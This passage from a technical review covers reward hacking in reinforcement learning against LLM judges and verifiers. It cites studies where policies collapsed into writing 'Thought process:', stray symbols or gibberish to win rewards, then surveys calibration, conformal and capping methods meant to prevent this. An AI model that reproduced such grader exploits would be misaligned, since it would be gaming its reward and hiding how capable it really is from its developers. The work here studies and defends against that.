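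The theory also assumes exact gradients and a grader that never rejects a correct output. An abstaining grader with a high threshold is unlikely to meet the second assumption. If it leaves many correct outputs unrewarded, the policy could stop producing them even while the correction works as intended.

### What this suggests about abstention

None of these experiments used a grader that could abstain, so applying their results to abstention takes an inference. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of the starting policy's wrong outputs. Nine of those ten percentage points come from borderline outputs, which it could easily have rejected, and the remaining point comes from outputs containing a trigger that it always accepts with 99% confidence. If the grader abstained whenever its confidence was below 95%, its false positive rate on the starting policy's outputs would fall from 10% to 1%. But the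 borderline errors this removes resemble random noise, which mostly delays learning. The grader would still accept the trigger every time, and that is the kind of error that caused plateaus and collapses in the experiments.

A confidence threshold could even make exploiting that error more rewarding than answering correctly. In Egashira's experiments with triggers, the grader accepted every correct answer, so a wrong answer with the trigger could at best earn the same reward. A grader that abstains below 95% confidence might accept only 60% of correct answers. If abstention earns nothing, correct answers would average 0.6, while a wrong answer with the trigger would still earn 1.

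This inference would be wrong if low-confidence errors are often systematic as well. A deterministic grader that gives a false proof a confidence of 0.8 will do so every time. If any score above 0.5 counted as acceptance, a policy could learn to write that proof, and a threshold of 0.95 would prevent this. Some of the strings that narrowly fooled judges may be errors of this type, in which case abstention would protect against systematic errors as well as noise.

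Confident errors might also be less systematic than they look. A judge that writes an analysis before its verdict can be 99.9% confident in "yes" on one attempt and in "no" on the next. An error that appears in half of the judge's attempts would be closer to the "python" trigger that worked 50% of the time, which did almost no harm. Some confident errors may also depend on details that a policy can't learn to reproduce. When the planted error was to accept any output within a certain length range, most policies never learned to exploit it reliably, and the error only delayed training.

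Developers could check part of this before training by grading the same wrong outputs several times. If the grader nearly always repeats its confident acceptances but often reverses its hesitant ones, the inference looks sound for that grader. Developers could test it more directly by planting triggers that produce different levels of confidence, then training one policy with a threshold and another without.

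## Grader accuracy and calibration measured during training

Egashira's group knew which errors their grader made because they had planted them. With a real grader, the only way to learn how its accuracy changes is to get gold labels for the policy's outputs during training. A few groups have done this. In some runs, the policy found an error and exploited it until its outputs were worthless. In others, the grader stayed about as accurate as it had been at the start.

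### A judge that accepted opening phrases

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, comparing each response with a reference answer. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that usually introduce a solution, such as "Thought process:". That phrase made up about 94% of the outputs, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

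Zhao's group then gave several judges ten nearly empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table shows how often some of the judges accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer, and their average acceptance rate over all ten responses and five sets of questions.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average, all responses and sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% | 80.6% |
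| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% | 6.0% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted the collapse. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a public test for graders that have a reference answer, and it agreed closely with human reviewers on 500 ordinary answers.

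The collapse makes sense given the rewards. On MATH, this judge would give an average reward of 0.88 to a policy that writes only "Thought process:", but 0.60 to a policy that solves 60% of the problems and has its wrong solutions rejected. Attempting the problems would earn a higher reward only once the policy solved more than 88% of them.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut the average acceptance rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that the reference answer is right, and accepts the response without checking it closely. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the same change reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

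Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

Fine-tuning worked much better on these responses. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time on average and still agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. Gupta and Joshi point out that this was only an offline test. No policy has been trained against the new judge for several hundred steps, which could expose its remaining errors.

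Judges of AI agents have similar weaknesses. On Gaia2, Meta's benchmark of simulated assistant tasks, an agent in training got past the LLM judge by overwhelming it with code-like strings.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tracked the gap between a grader's rewards and gold labels throughout training in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. A rule-based program first compared the policy's answer with the answer key. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones in unexpected formats, such as 45° when the key has π/4. In some runs, a small language model therefore rechecked each answer the program rejected.

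They first used an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for the second opinion. They then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of correct grading, which made it more accurate on fixed data. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers against the answer key, and used those grades as the gold labels.

| Second opinion from | Precision on fixed data | Recall on fixed data | Accepts stray symbols | Accepts gibberish | Reward compared with GPT-4o's verdicts |
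|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | Stayed close |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Diverged after about 450 steps |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | Within 0.004 throughout |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Both columns cover only answers that the rule-based program had not already accepted.

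With the fine-tuned model as the grader, the reward surged after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's ratings of the policy's answers fell sharply. The policy was answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with long meaningless text. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, barely above the 55.0% from using the rules alone. The untuned model graded fixed data less accurately, but the policy trained with it scored 57.3%.

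The reward also diverged from the gold label on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, the divergence began at about step 400. On a set of general science questions, it began after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to roughly 0.2. The policy trained on the science questions finished with a score of 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its starting score of 36.4%.

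Testing the graders for weaknesses beforehand would have only partly predicted which ones the policy exploited. xVerify resisted every kind of attack, and the policy never exploited it. But the untuned model accepted stray symbols nearly as often as the fine-tuned one, and gibberish twice as often, yet the policy exploited neither weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the untuned model's weaknesses. The important difference may also not show up in averages over many strings, because a policy needs only one string that works nearly every time.

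The two models' prompts may have mattered too. In the tests on fixed data, the fine-tuned model saw the question and both answers, while the untuned one saw only the answers. If the training runs used these same prompts, some of the damage that Huang's group attribute to fine-tuning may have come from including the question, which made judges much easier to fool in Zhao's tests.

xVerify gives its verdict directly, whereas the other two models write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that this protects it, because there is no written reasoning for the policy's text to steer. That can't be a complete explanation. Zhao's prompt also required a bare yes or no, and most of the general-purpose judges failed badly. xVerify's training for the task probably matters at least as much.

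GPT-4o is an imperfect gold label for this purpose. It agreed very closely with people on 1,000 ordinary answers, but in Zhao's tests it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step" as the answer to 53.6% of GSM8K problems. A small gap between xVerify and GPT-4o therefore rules out only the exploits that GPT-4o would reject. The policy's accuracy on competition problems kept rising until the run ended at about step 550, which offers some independent reassurance.

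### Leaky tests that policies did not exploit

A policy can also train for a long time on a grader with many false positives without exploiting them further. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the tests that come with MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, and a program that passes them can still be wrong. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per task.

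Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps with either the original tests or the additional ones as the grader, using five random seeds for each and no KL penalty. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the policies trained on the stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of those trained on the original tests, and the data were inconsistent with a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The rate of rewarded false positives leveled off within the first few steps and did not grow when training was continued to 800 steps. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the rate stayed flat in one and declined in the other.

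The policies seem to have kept making mistakes they already made before training. Untrained models wrote the same wrong programs, and the largest group of false positives contained 55 different programs with no sign of a common trick. Sampling 16 programs per task before training predicted where false positives would occur, with a correlation of 0.80 between the forecast and the false positives rewarded in training.

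A weak test for one programming task accepts particular wrong programs for that task only, whereas the planted word "python" worked on every arithmetic problem. The policy would have to learn a separate exploit for each programming task, and each exploit would look much like an ordinary mistake.

The earlier argument about hard prompts implies some growth even without a common trick, because training makes any accepted program more common on tasks the policy can't solve. Zhang's runs may not have optimized hard enough for this effect to appear. The models were also very small, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

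The study also shows that the false positive count depends heavily on the gold label. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs from the first model that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that only about 48% were actually wrong. Treating the additional tests as the truth would therefore have about doubled the false positive count.

### Calibration on the policy's own outputs

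None of these graders reported a confidence, so the runs can't show whether confidence remained accurate. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured this by checking every training output against an answer key that their grader never saw. They ran 100 steps with 256 outputs per step, which gave them 25,600 outputs with both a confidence and a gold label.

For comparison, they trained another policy with what they call the softmax judge, built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. The softmax judge received the same prompt and calibration data, but its confidence came from the probability of the token it would write as its verdict.

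| Measured on the policy's outputs during training | Calibrated grader | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The calibrated grader's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them didn't grow. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost matching the 76.9% of a policy trained on the answer key. A policy trained on random rewards reached only 72.8%, so the improvement came from the grader. Responses became about a quarter longer, but they lengthened just as much for the policy trained on the answer key, so the added length doesn't suggest that the policy exploited the grader.

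This is good evidence that a grader's confidence can stay calibrated through some training. It is weaker evidence that calibration prevented exploitation, because the softmax judge's average reward also stayed below the policy's accuracy. Neither policy exploited its grader. Because they did only one run with each grader, Agnihotri and Kapoor don't claim that the calibrated grader produced a better policy than the softmax judge.

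An average gap below zero can also coexist with overconfidence on some outputs. Expected calibration error adds up the gaps in both directions, while in the average reward they partly cancel. If the overall gap was −0.05 and the calibration error was 0.074, underconfident bins contributed about 0.062 and overconfident ones about 0.012. Spread over half of the outputs, that 0.012 would make their confidence too high by about 2 percentage points, which could be harmless. If it all came from a tenth of the outputs, the excess would be 12 points, and a 95% threshold would be unreliable if those outputs had the highest scores. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of outputs above a high threshold during training.

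Its ranking results show that the highest-scoring answer can be wrong when correct answers are scarce. In groups of eight with exactly one correct answer, the calibrated grader ranked the correct answer first 59.3% of the time. In the other cases, about 41%, a wrong answer scored at least as high as the correct one. The softmax judge ranked the correct answer first 52.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

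The test also favoured the grader. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, the company that built it. They trained one policy per reward, on mathematics alone and with a single random seed. The grader had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a small grader would supervise a stronger model.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's run was also short. Their policy wrote 25,600 outputs in total. Huang's policy wrote 8,192 per step and had written about 3.7 million, more than 100 times as many, when it began exploiting the fine-tuned verifier. The runs also differed in learning rate and other settings, so these counts don't precisely measure optimization pressure, but a policy that writes so few outputs has little chance of finding a rare error.

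### The same grader on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts before training. They used the same grader but added partial credit for wrong solutions that got far before their first error.

This time the grader was overconfident. Its average confidence that an answer was correct was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were. If developers had counted a confidence above 0.5 as acceptance, the grader would have accepted 65% of correct answers and 9% to 10% of wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers, taking 9.5% as the midpoint, would be

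(0.17 × 0.65) / (0.17 × 0.65 + 0.83 × 0.095) ≈ 58%

So about 42% of the accepted answers were wrong. The paper doesn't report this figure, but it follows from the numbers it gives.

The grader accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout training, and longer wrong answers tended to get lower rewards, so the policy hadn't learned a trigger for false acceptances. As in the earlier example with hard prompts, the error rate among accepted answers was high because the problems were hard. If the policy had been right 60% of the time, with the same acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, about 91% of accepted answers would have been correct. A threshold of 0.95 would presumably have done better than 0.5, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

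A change in the share of correct answers could also explain the miscalibration. Of the 1,024 answers used to calibrate the grader, 36% were correct. Suppose its scores for correct and wrong answers were distributed as before, and only the share of correct answers fell to 17%. The true odds that an answer with a given score is correct would then shrink by a factor of

(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.36 / 0.64) ≈ 0.36

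An answer with a confidence of 0.95 has stated odds of 19 to 1. Its true odds would be about 6.9 to 1, so it would be correct about 87% of the time.

The same explanation fits the grader's slight underconfidence in the longer run. At the start, the policy got at least half of its attempts right on 3,826 of those 5,584 problems, so its accuracy was probably well above 36%. A grader calibrated at 36% would tend to underrate its answers. If so, the grader's underconfidence would shrink whenever the problems got harder, even if it scored any given answer the same way.

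Training on this reward still raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.9 points in 50 steps, compared with 3.1 points for training on the answer key. A grader can improve a policy on average even when it is too unreliable for developers to trust the outputs it accepts.

### High scores in code and science

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested the grader on fixed answers that other models had written in five subjects. The table shows how many of the answers it scored above 0.9 were correct. The scores are from before calibration, and no policy was training against the grader.

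| Subject | Correct among all answers | Answers scored above 0.9 | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 224 | 94% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 50% | 197 | 91% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 36% | 128 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 49 | 76% |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 60% | 487 | 74% |

The programming result is the most worrying. The grader scored nearly half of the 1,024 programs above 0.9, and more than a quarter of those were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the grader reading programs without running them, which makes it easy to miss an unusual input on which a program fails. The science figure rests on only 49 answers, so it is much less certain.

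Recalibrating on 100 labelled programs reduced the expected calibration error for code from 0.142 to 0.090. But it left the order of the answers unchanged, so an abstaining grader with a 95% threshold would probably accept very few programs.

These errors were present in each subject before any optimization. A policy trained on the programming scores would start out producing many outputs that the grader is confidently wrong about, though Zhang's results suggest that it might not learn to produce more of them.

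### How often researchers measure this

Gupta and Joshi found that nearly all the error rates in the literature come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that such tests understate how often a policy will produce errors it can exploit, but they report that no study had measured this directly during reinforcement learning. They hypothesize that the error rates of graders with an answer key change as the policy improves. Their main evidence is *Variation in Verification*, which compared different generators but involved no training.

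*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) reports a grader's accuracy over the course of training. The training rewarded answers that matched the majority of the policy's own answers. In one run, the accuracy of these rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The policy was in effect its own grader, so each update changed the grader too.

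*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) used judges that check an answer against a list of criteria, and examined the criteria that a policy newly got credit for during training. With a weak judge of medical answers, the undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39% to 65%. The share showed no such trend with a strong judge. This supports the concern about weak graders more directly than most of the evidence, although it covers only medicine.

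Across the 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's harm depends less on how common it is than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. The runs described here mostly fit that conclusion. "Thought process:" was easy to write and worked on almost every question, whereas the flaws in MBPP's tests were scattered and specific. However, the hard-problem run shows that many accepted outputs can be wrong even when the policy has found nothing to exploit.

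The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

### What a decisive measurement would log

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, with a gold reward alongside the training reward. For an abstaining grader, researchers should measure the error rate among outputs above the confidence threshold at regular intervals, since this is the essential number, and report it with coverage.

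Agnihotri and Kapoor's design makes this easy to measure in mathematics. The grader doesn't see the answer key, which the researchers use only to give every output a gold label. They say they will release every output and reward from their runs. Anyone could then calculate the error rate among outputs scored above 0.95 for their 100 steps, separately for easy and hard problems.

When gold labels must come from experts, the experts should again label mainly accepted outputs, especially for prompts where acceptance was rare before training. They would need to label about 435 accepted outputs at each of the two times to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, at the 5% significance level.

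The gold label should also come from a source that doesn't share the grader's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the separate judge that supplied the gold labels. A program with a hidden answer key would be safer than a second language model. People would still need to review some of the disagreements, as Zhang's audit showed.

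The training run has to be long enough for exploitation to appear, which took 200 to 450 steps in Huang's experiments. Several seeds are also necessary, because only half of the runs that Li's group trained against the original Qwen3-30B judge on MATH collapsed. To test the case that matters most for weak supervision, the grader should be less capable than the policy and have no access to the answer key. None of the runs with logged confidences met both conditions.

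Training a second policy on the answer key instead of the grader's verdicts would help identify the cause of any change. The same frozen grader would score this policy's outputs, but the scores would not be used to train it. If the error rate above the threshold rose equally for both policies at the same level of accuracy, the likely cause would be that policies write harder-to-grade outputs as they improve. If it rose only for the policy trained on the grader's verdicts, the cause would be optimization against the grader.

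## Keeping the policy where the grader's confidence is valid

Developers who rely on measurements during training find out that a grader's confidence has become unreliable only after the fact. Other methods are meant to prevent this, either by keeping the policy close to the outputs on which developers checked the grader or by repeating the check as the outputs change. Many of these methods come from protein and materials design, where an optimizer searches for inputs that a fitted model scores highly, much as a policy does with a grader.

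### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around a new prediction. Suppose a model predicts how brightly a protein will glow, and its developers have measured 99 proteins that weren't in its training data. They sort the 99 prediction errors by size and find that the 90th smallest is 0.3. If the model predicts 1.2 for a new protein, the interval runs from 0.9 to 1.5.

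The interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time if the new protein is exchangeable with the 99, meaning every ordering of the 100 proteins is equally likely. The new protein's error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though the intervals will then be wide.

Statisticians call this probability "coverage", which is different from an abstaining grader's coverage, so "conformal coverage" is clearer here. To use the method, a grader could list the verdicts that its past errors leave plausible and abstain when both "correct" and "wrong" are on the list. But a 95% guarantee applies to all outputs together. If the grader accepts only 20% of outputs and the 5% it may get wrong all fall among them, a quarter of the accepted outputs could be wrong.

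### When the model chooses its own test cases

Using the model to design new proteins breaks exchangeability, because the designs come from a different distribution than the measured proteins, and that distribution depends on the model's errors. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). The fitted model changes which inputs appear, but the true label of any input stays the same. Reinforcement learning against a grader of finished answers fits this description, since training changes which proofs the policy writes but not which proofs are valid.

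Their remedy is to weight each calibration example by its likelihood ratio:

v(x) = probability of x under the new distribution / probability of x under the old one

If one kind of example has become three times as common, each example of that kind gets three times the weight. The new input also gets a weight, because its error is unknown and could be larger than all the others. The interval is then wide enough to cover 90% of the total weight.

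If the engineer has no separate calibration set, the weights must also reflect how each measurement influenced the design, which can require refitting the model many times. A separate set avoids this. For a language-model grader, the set would contain labelled outputs that developers don't use to train the grader or to choose which version of the policy to keep.

The guarantee requires that the old distribution could have produced anything the new one does, and that the ratios are known. Language models meet both conditions in principle, because they give every possible text some probability and developers can compute it. But the ratios can get large enough to cause problems. For example, developers might label 1,000 of the starting policy's outputs, and training might then make one unusual kind of output dominant.

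| Kind of output | Starting policy | Trained policy | Weight of each | Calibration outputs | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 10% | 0.10 | 990 | 100 |
| Unusual | 1% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 900 |

Ten outputs now carry 90% of the calibration weight, and the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. A new unusual output has a weight of 90 out of 1,090, or 8.3%. For 95% conformal coverage, the method can leave out only 5% of the weight, so it has to allow for an error of any size on that output. The guarantee still holds, but the output's interval includes every possible value, so a grader would abstain on every unusual output.

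Since the weights average about 1, a finite 95% interval for an output that has become M times as likely requires about 19 × M calibration labels, or 1,710 in this example.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness had been measured. They fitted a model to between 96 and 384 of the variants, then sampled designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). This is the optimal KL-penalized policy when the starting distribution is uniform and λ = 1/β. With a 90% target on the blue fluorescence data, conformal coverage never rose above 92.4%, so the intervals were barely wider than necessary. But under the strongest optimization, with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals contained the entire range of brightness in the data.

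In a second test, on virus shells for gene therapy, Fannjiang and colleagues used 10,000 calibration examples. Almost no designs had infinite intervals up to a λ of 4, but more than 17% did at a λ of 7. They recommend using the intervals to decide how hard to optimize. That may also be the method's best use for graders, because a sharp rise in infinite intervals would show developers that the policy has left the region their labels cover.

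### Capping how much likelier an output can become

Developers can also limit the ratios directly. If training makes no output more than M times as likely as it was under the starting policy, then any set of outputs with starting probability p has a probability of at most

M × p

after training. Confident errors that make up 0.1% of the starting policy's outputs can therefore reach at most 2% with M = 20. The developers don't need to know what the errors look like. Best-of-n sampling obeys this bound with M = n, because it can return an output only if the model wrote it in one of n attempts.

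The KL penalty limits how much more likely the optimal policy can make any output, though often very loosely. With rewards between 0 and 1, that policy makes no output more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This limit is 2.7 times at β = 1, about 22,000 times at β = 0.1, and too large to matter in practice at β = 0.001.

A limit on the average KL divergence is much weaker than a cap on every ratio. Suppose a type of error starts at one in a million outputs for a prompt. Limiting the KL divergence for that prompt to 1 still lets the error grow to about 9.5% of outputs, because the average includes the ordinary outputs that hardly changed. A cap of M = 2.7 also keeps the divergence below 1 but holds the error below three in a million. Averaging over prompts weakens the limit further. The policy could produce nothing but the error on 1% of prompts with an average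 divergence of only 0.14.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) choose the cap from labelled data. They start with a policy whose losses are known to be acceptable, such as a model already in use, and label a sample of its outputs. They reweight those labels to estimate the optimized policy's average loss under different caps. Their method starts from the strictest cap and loosens it only as long as every cap so far has met the tolerance, with a margin for the unseen test case. Picking the loosest cap that looks safe would run into the optimizer's curse, because it favours caps whose risk the data happen to understate. The method then enforces the chosen cap by discarding some of the model's proposed outputs.

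The method guarantees that the average loss stays within the tolerance, even with a limited number of labels. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't change and that replacing one calibration example has little effect on the chosen cap. When Prinster and colleagues designed biological sequences this way, moderate limits on risk sometimes led to better designs than no limit, because the optimizer wasted fewer evaluations on sequences that couldn't work.

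For a grader, the loss could be 1 when it accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise. Outputs on which the grader abstains would then need no gold labels, because their loss is 0 whether or not they are correct. However, controlling this loss limits accepted errors as a share of all outputs, so a grader that accepts few outputs would need a stricter tolerance to keep errors rare among those it accepts.

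A cap limits correct outputs as well as errors. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a cap of 20 prevents training from raising that above 20%. The cap can also bind when nothing important has changed, because the ratio is computed on exact texts. If training makes each token of a 500-token solution 2% more likely, the whole solution becomes about 20,000 times as likely. Conformal weighting has the same problem, and by the earlier formula it would need about 380,000 labels to give a finite interval for that solution. Computing the ratio for broad kinds of solution would give smaller numbers, but the guarantee could then fail if the error rate within a kind changes.

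### Source critics

A source critic replaces the ratio with a learned measure of resemblance. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, train a second network, the critic, to give higher scores to recorded examples than to the optimizer's designs. They limit how steeply its score can change, so the gap between the two average scores estimates the distance between the two distributions. The optimizer then looks for a design z that maximizes the fitted model's prediction, subject to

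average critic score of the recorded examples − critic score of z ≤ 0

A design must therefore look at least as typical as the average recorded example. This test is strict, because half of the recorded examples would fail it if the critic's scores were spread evenly around their average. In practice, the method turns the constraint into a penalty, adjusts the penalty's weight as the search proceeds, and retrains the critic on new designs. It needs no new gold labels, but it does not guarantee that the fitted model is accurate on designs that pass.

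Across eight tasks, including DNA, molecule and robot design, the method had an average rank of 3.8 when each method could propose only one design. The next best method averaged 5.5. One task was to design molecules that strongly repel water and have few rings. Few recorded molecules had rings, and the fitted model's typical error was 25.5 for molecules with at least two rings, compared with 4.6 for all molecules. In Yao and colleagues' example, the unconstrained search chose a molecule with two rings, while the constrained search chose a long chain with no rings.

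The constraint matters less when developers can check more designs. On the molecule task, the single proposed design scored 21 on average with the constraint and −53 without it, although both varied widely between runs. When 128 designs from each method were tested and the best was kept, the unconstrained search scored slightly higher, 135 to 122. Training a policy is more like the single-design case, because nobody checks most of the outputs it reinforces. But a critic would miss errors that look ordinary, as would the detectors of unfamiliar outputs discussed earlier.

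### Lowering scores where the optimizer wants to go

Conservative objective models change the scorer and leave the optimizer free. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, start from recorded examples and take 50 steps of gradient ascent, changing each input in whatever direction raises the model's score. They then train the model to minimize

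prediction error on the data + c × (average score of the inputs found − average score of the data)

where c sets how conservative the model is. Because the model changes as it learns, they repeat the search throughout training. The final optimization takes the same number of steps as these searches, so it should stay in the region where the training has lowered the scores.

A simplified model makes the effect easier to see. If the scorer could set the score of each kind of input separately, and prediction error is half the squared difference, the best score for a kind with average true value y would be

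y − c × (R − 1)

where R is how many times as common that kind is among the inputs found as in the data. With c = 0.05, a kind that the search finds 11 times as often loses 0.5. The deduction is the same whether inputs of that kind are good or bad. An output that is always correct would score 0.5, and an abstaining grader would no longer accept it.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model doesn't overestimate inputs near the data. Their method was the best on four of seven tasks. They also warn that if c is too large, the optimizer can't leave the data. This may have happened in one of Yao's tests, a DNA-binding task, where the method's single proposed design scored 0.439 in every run, the same as the best recorded example. In another test, on a simple two-dimensional function, the method failed in the opposite way, averaging −3,099 when the best recorded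 example scored −13.

As with Bukharin's retraining, nobody checks whether the inputs found by the search are bad, so the grader could learn to reject good but unfamiliar answers. The lowered scores also can't be used as calibrated probabilities. Since gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text, a version for language models would probably have to use outputs from a policy trained against the grader.

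### Refitting the grader as the policy changes

A reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly has to make compromises, and the best compromise for the starting policy's outputs may not be the best for a later policy's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that more labels on the starting policy's outputs can't fix this. Its method periodically pauses training to refit the reward model to the original preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs the current policy is more likely to write.

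A pair's weight is the product of its two answers' likelihood ratios, so if both answers have become 10 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 100. The method needs no new labels, but its error bound is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight rises from 1 to 100, keeping the same bound would take about 10,000 times as many pairs. Developers can reduce the weights, for example by taking their square roots, which makes the estimate less noisy but somewhat biased.

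Ackermann and colleagues report that reweighting produces better summaries and chatbot answers than standard training. But it can't teach a reward model about an error that appears in none of its labelled pairs.

Several methods from 2026 update the reward model with new data during training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model on new preferences from a simulator and updating the policy. It reports that earlier online methods collapse after some number of batches, and that a small change to the policy update prevents this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also uses information from inside the policy to update the reward model frequently and with little compute.

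*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on groups of the policy's own responses without new human labels. Part of the model learns to predict the average reward that the model itself gives each group. This may keep the reward model consistent as the policy changes, but it adds no independent evidence about which outputs are correct. If the model overrates a whole group of false proofs, the average it learns to predict would also be too high.

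Developers who need valid confidence have to get gold labels for the current policy's outputs. To confirm that the error rate among accepted outputs is still below 5%, they need to label only accepted outputs. They also need to label abstained outputs if they want to know whether a looser threshold would be safe. Each check needs more labels when developers run several, because every check is another chance to pass an unreliable grader by luck. To limit the chance of any such mistake to 5% across 20 checks, each check requires 117 accepted outputs without an error, or 2,340 in total. Even a grader with a true error rate of 2% would pass such a check only 9% of the time, so realistic checks would need larger samples and allow some errors.

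### Checks that can run continuously

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) avoids fixing the number of checks in advance. The setting is an organization, such as a hospital, that uses a specialized model and keeps updating it. The model answers a question, a confidence score determines whether the answer is released, and a reliable program's pass-or-fail verdict serves as the gold label. The aim is to keep the error rate among released answers below a tolerance at all times.

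The method tests 15 possible thresholds at once. For each one, it keeps a running product that starts at 1 and changes whenever an answer would pass that threshold. With a tolerance of 5% and a stake of 0.5, the product is multiplied by

- 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025 if the answer is correct
- 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525 if it is wrong

If the threshold's true error rate is 5% or more, the product doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the product has at most a 1 in 600 chance of ever reaching 600, however often anyone checks it. The method certifies a threshold when its product reaches a limit such as 600, and releases answers using the loosest certified threshold.

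In this example, certification takes 260 accepted answers if all of them are correct, and each error cancels about 26 correct ones. With a true error rate of 2%, certification takes about 570 accepted answers. At 4%, it takes about 5,700 even with the best choice of stake. Khosravi and Huo prove that no sequential test can make this number grow more slowly as the error rate approaches the tolerance.

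The basic method needs gold labels on abstained answers, because those answers show whether looser thresholds are safe. If developers label only released answers, the guarantee still holds, but the method can't move to a looser threshold. They can also label a random sample of all answers. If they label a tenth, certification takes up to about ten times as many rounds, so the total number of labels stays roughly the same.

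The guarantee is that, with high probability, the error rate among released answers never exceeds the tolerance by more than a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. It assumes that looser thresholds are never safer than stricter ones. The earlier grader that gave wrong outputs 0.99 and correct ones 0.96 violates this assumption. The guarantee also assumes that a certified threshold stays safe as the policy changes. If that is doubtful, developers can cancel all certificates at regular intervals and start again, which takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds each time.

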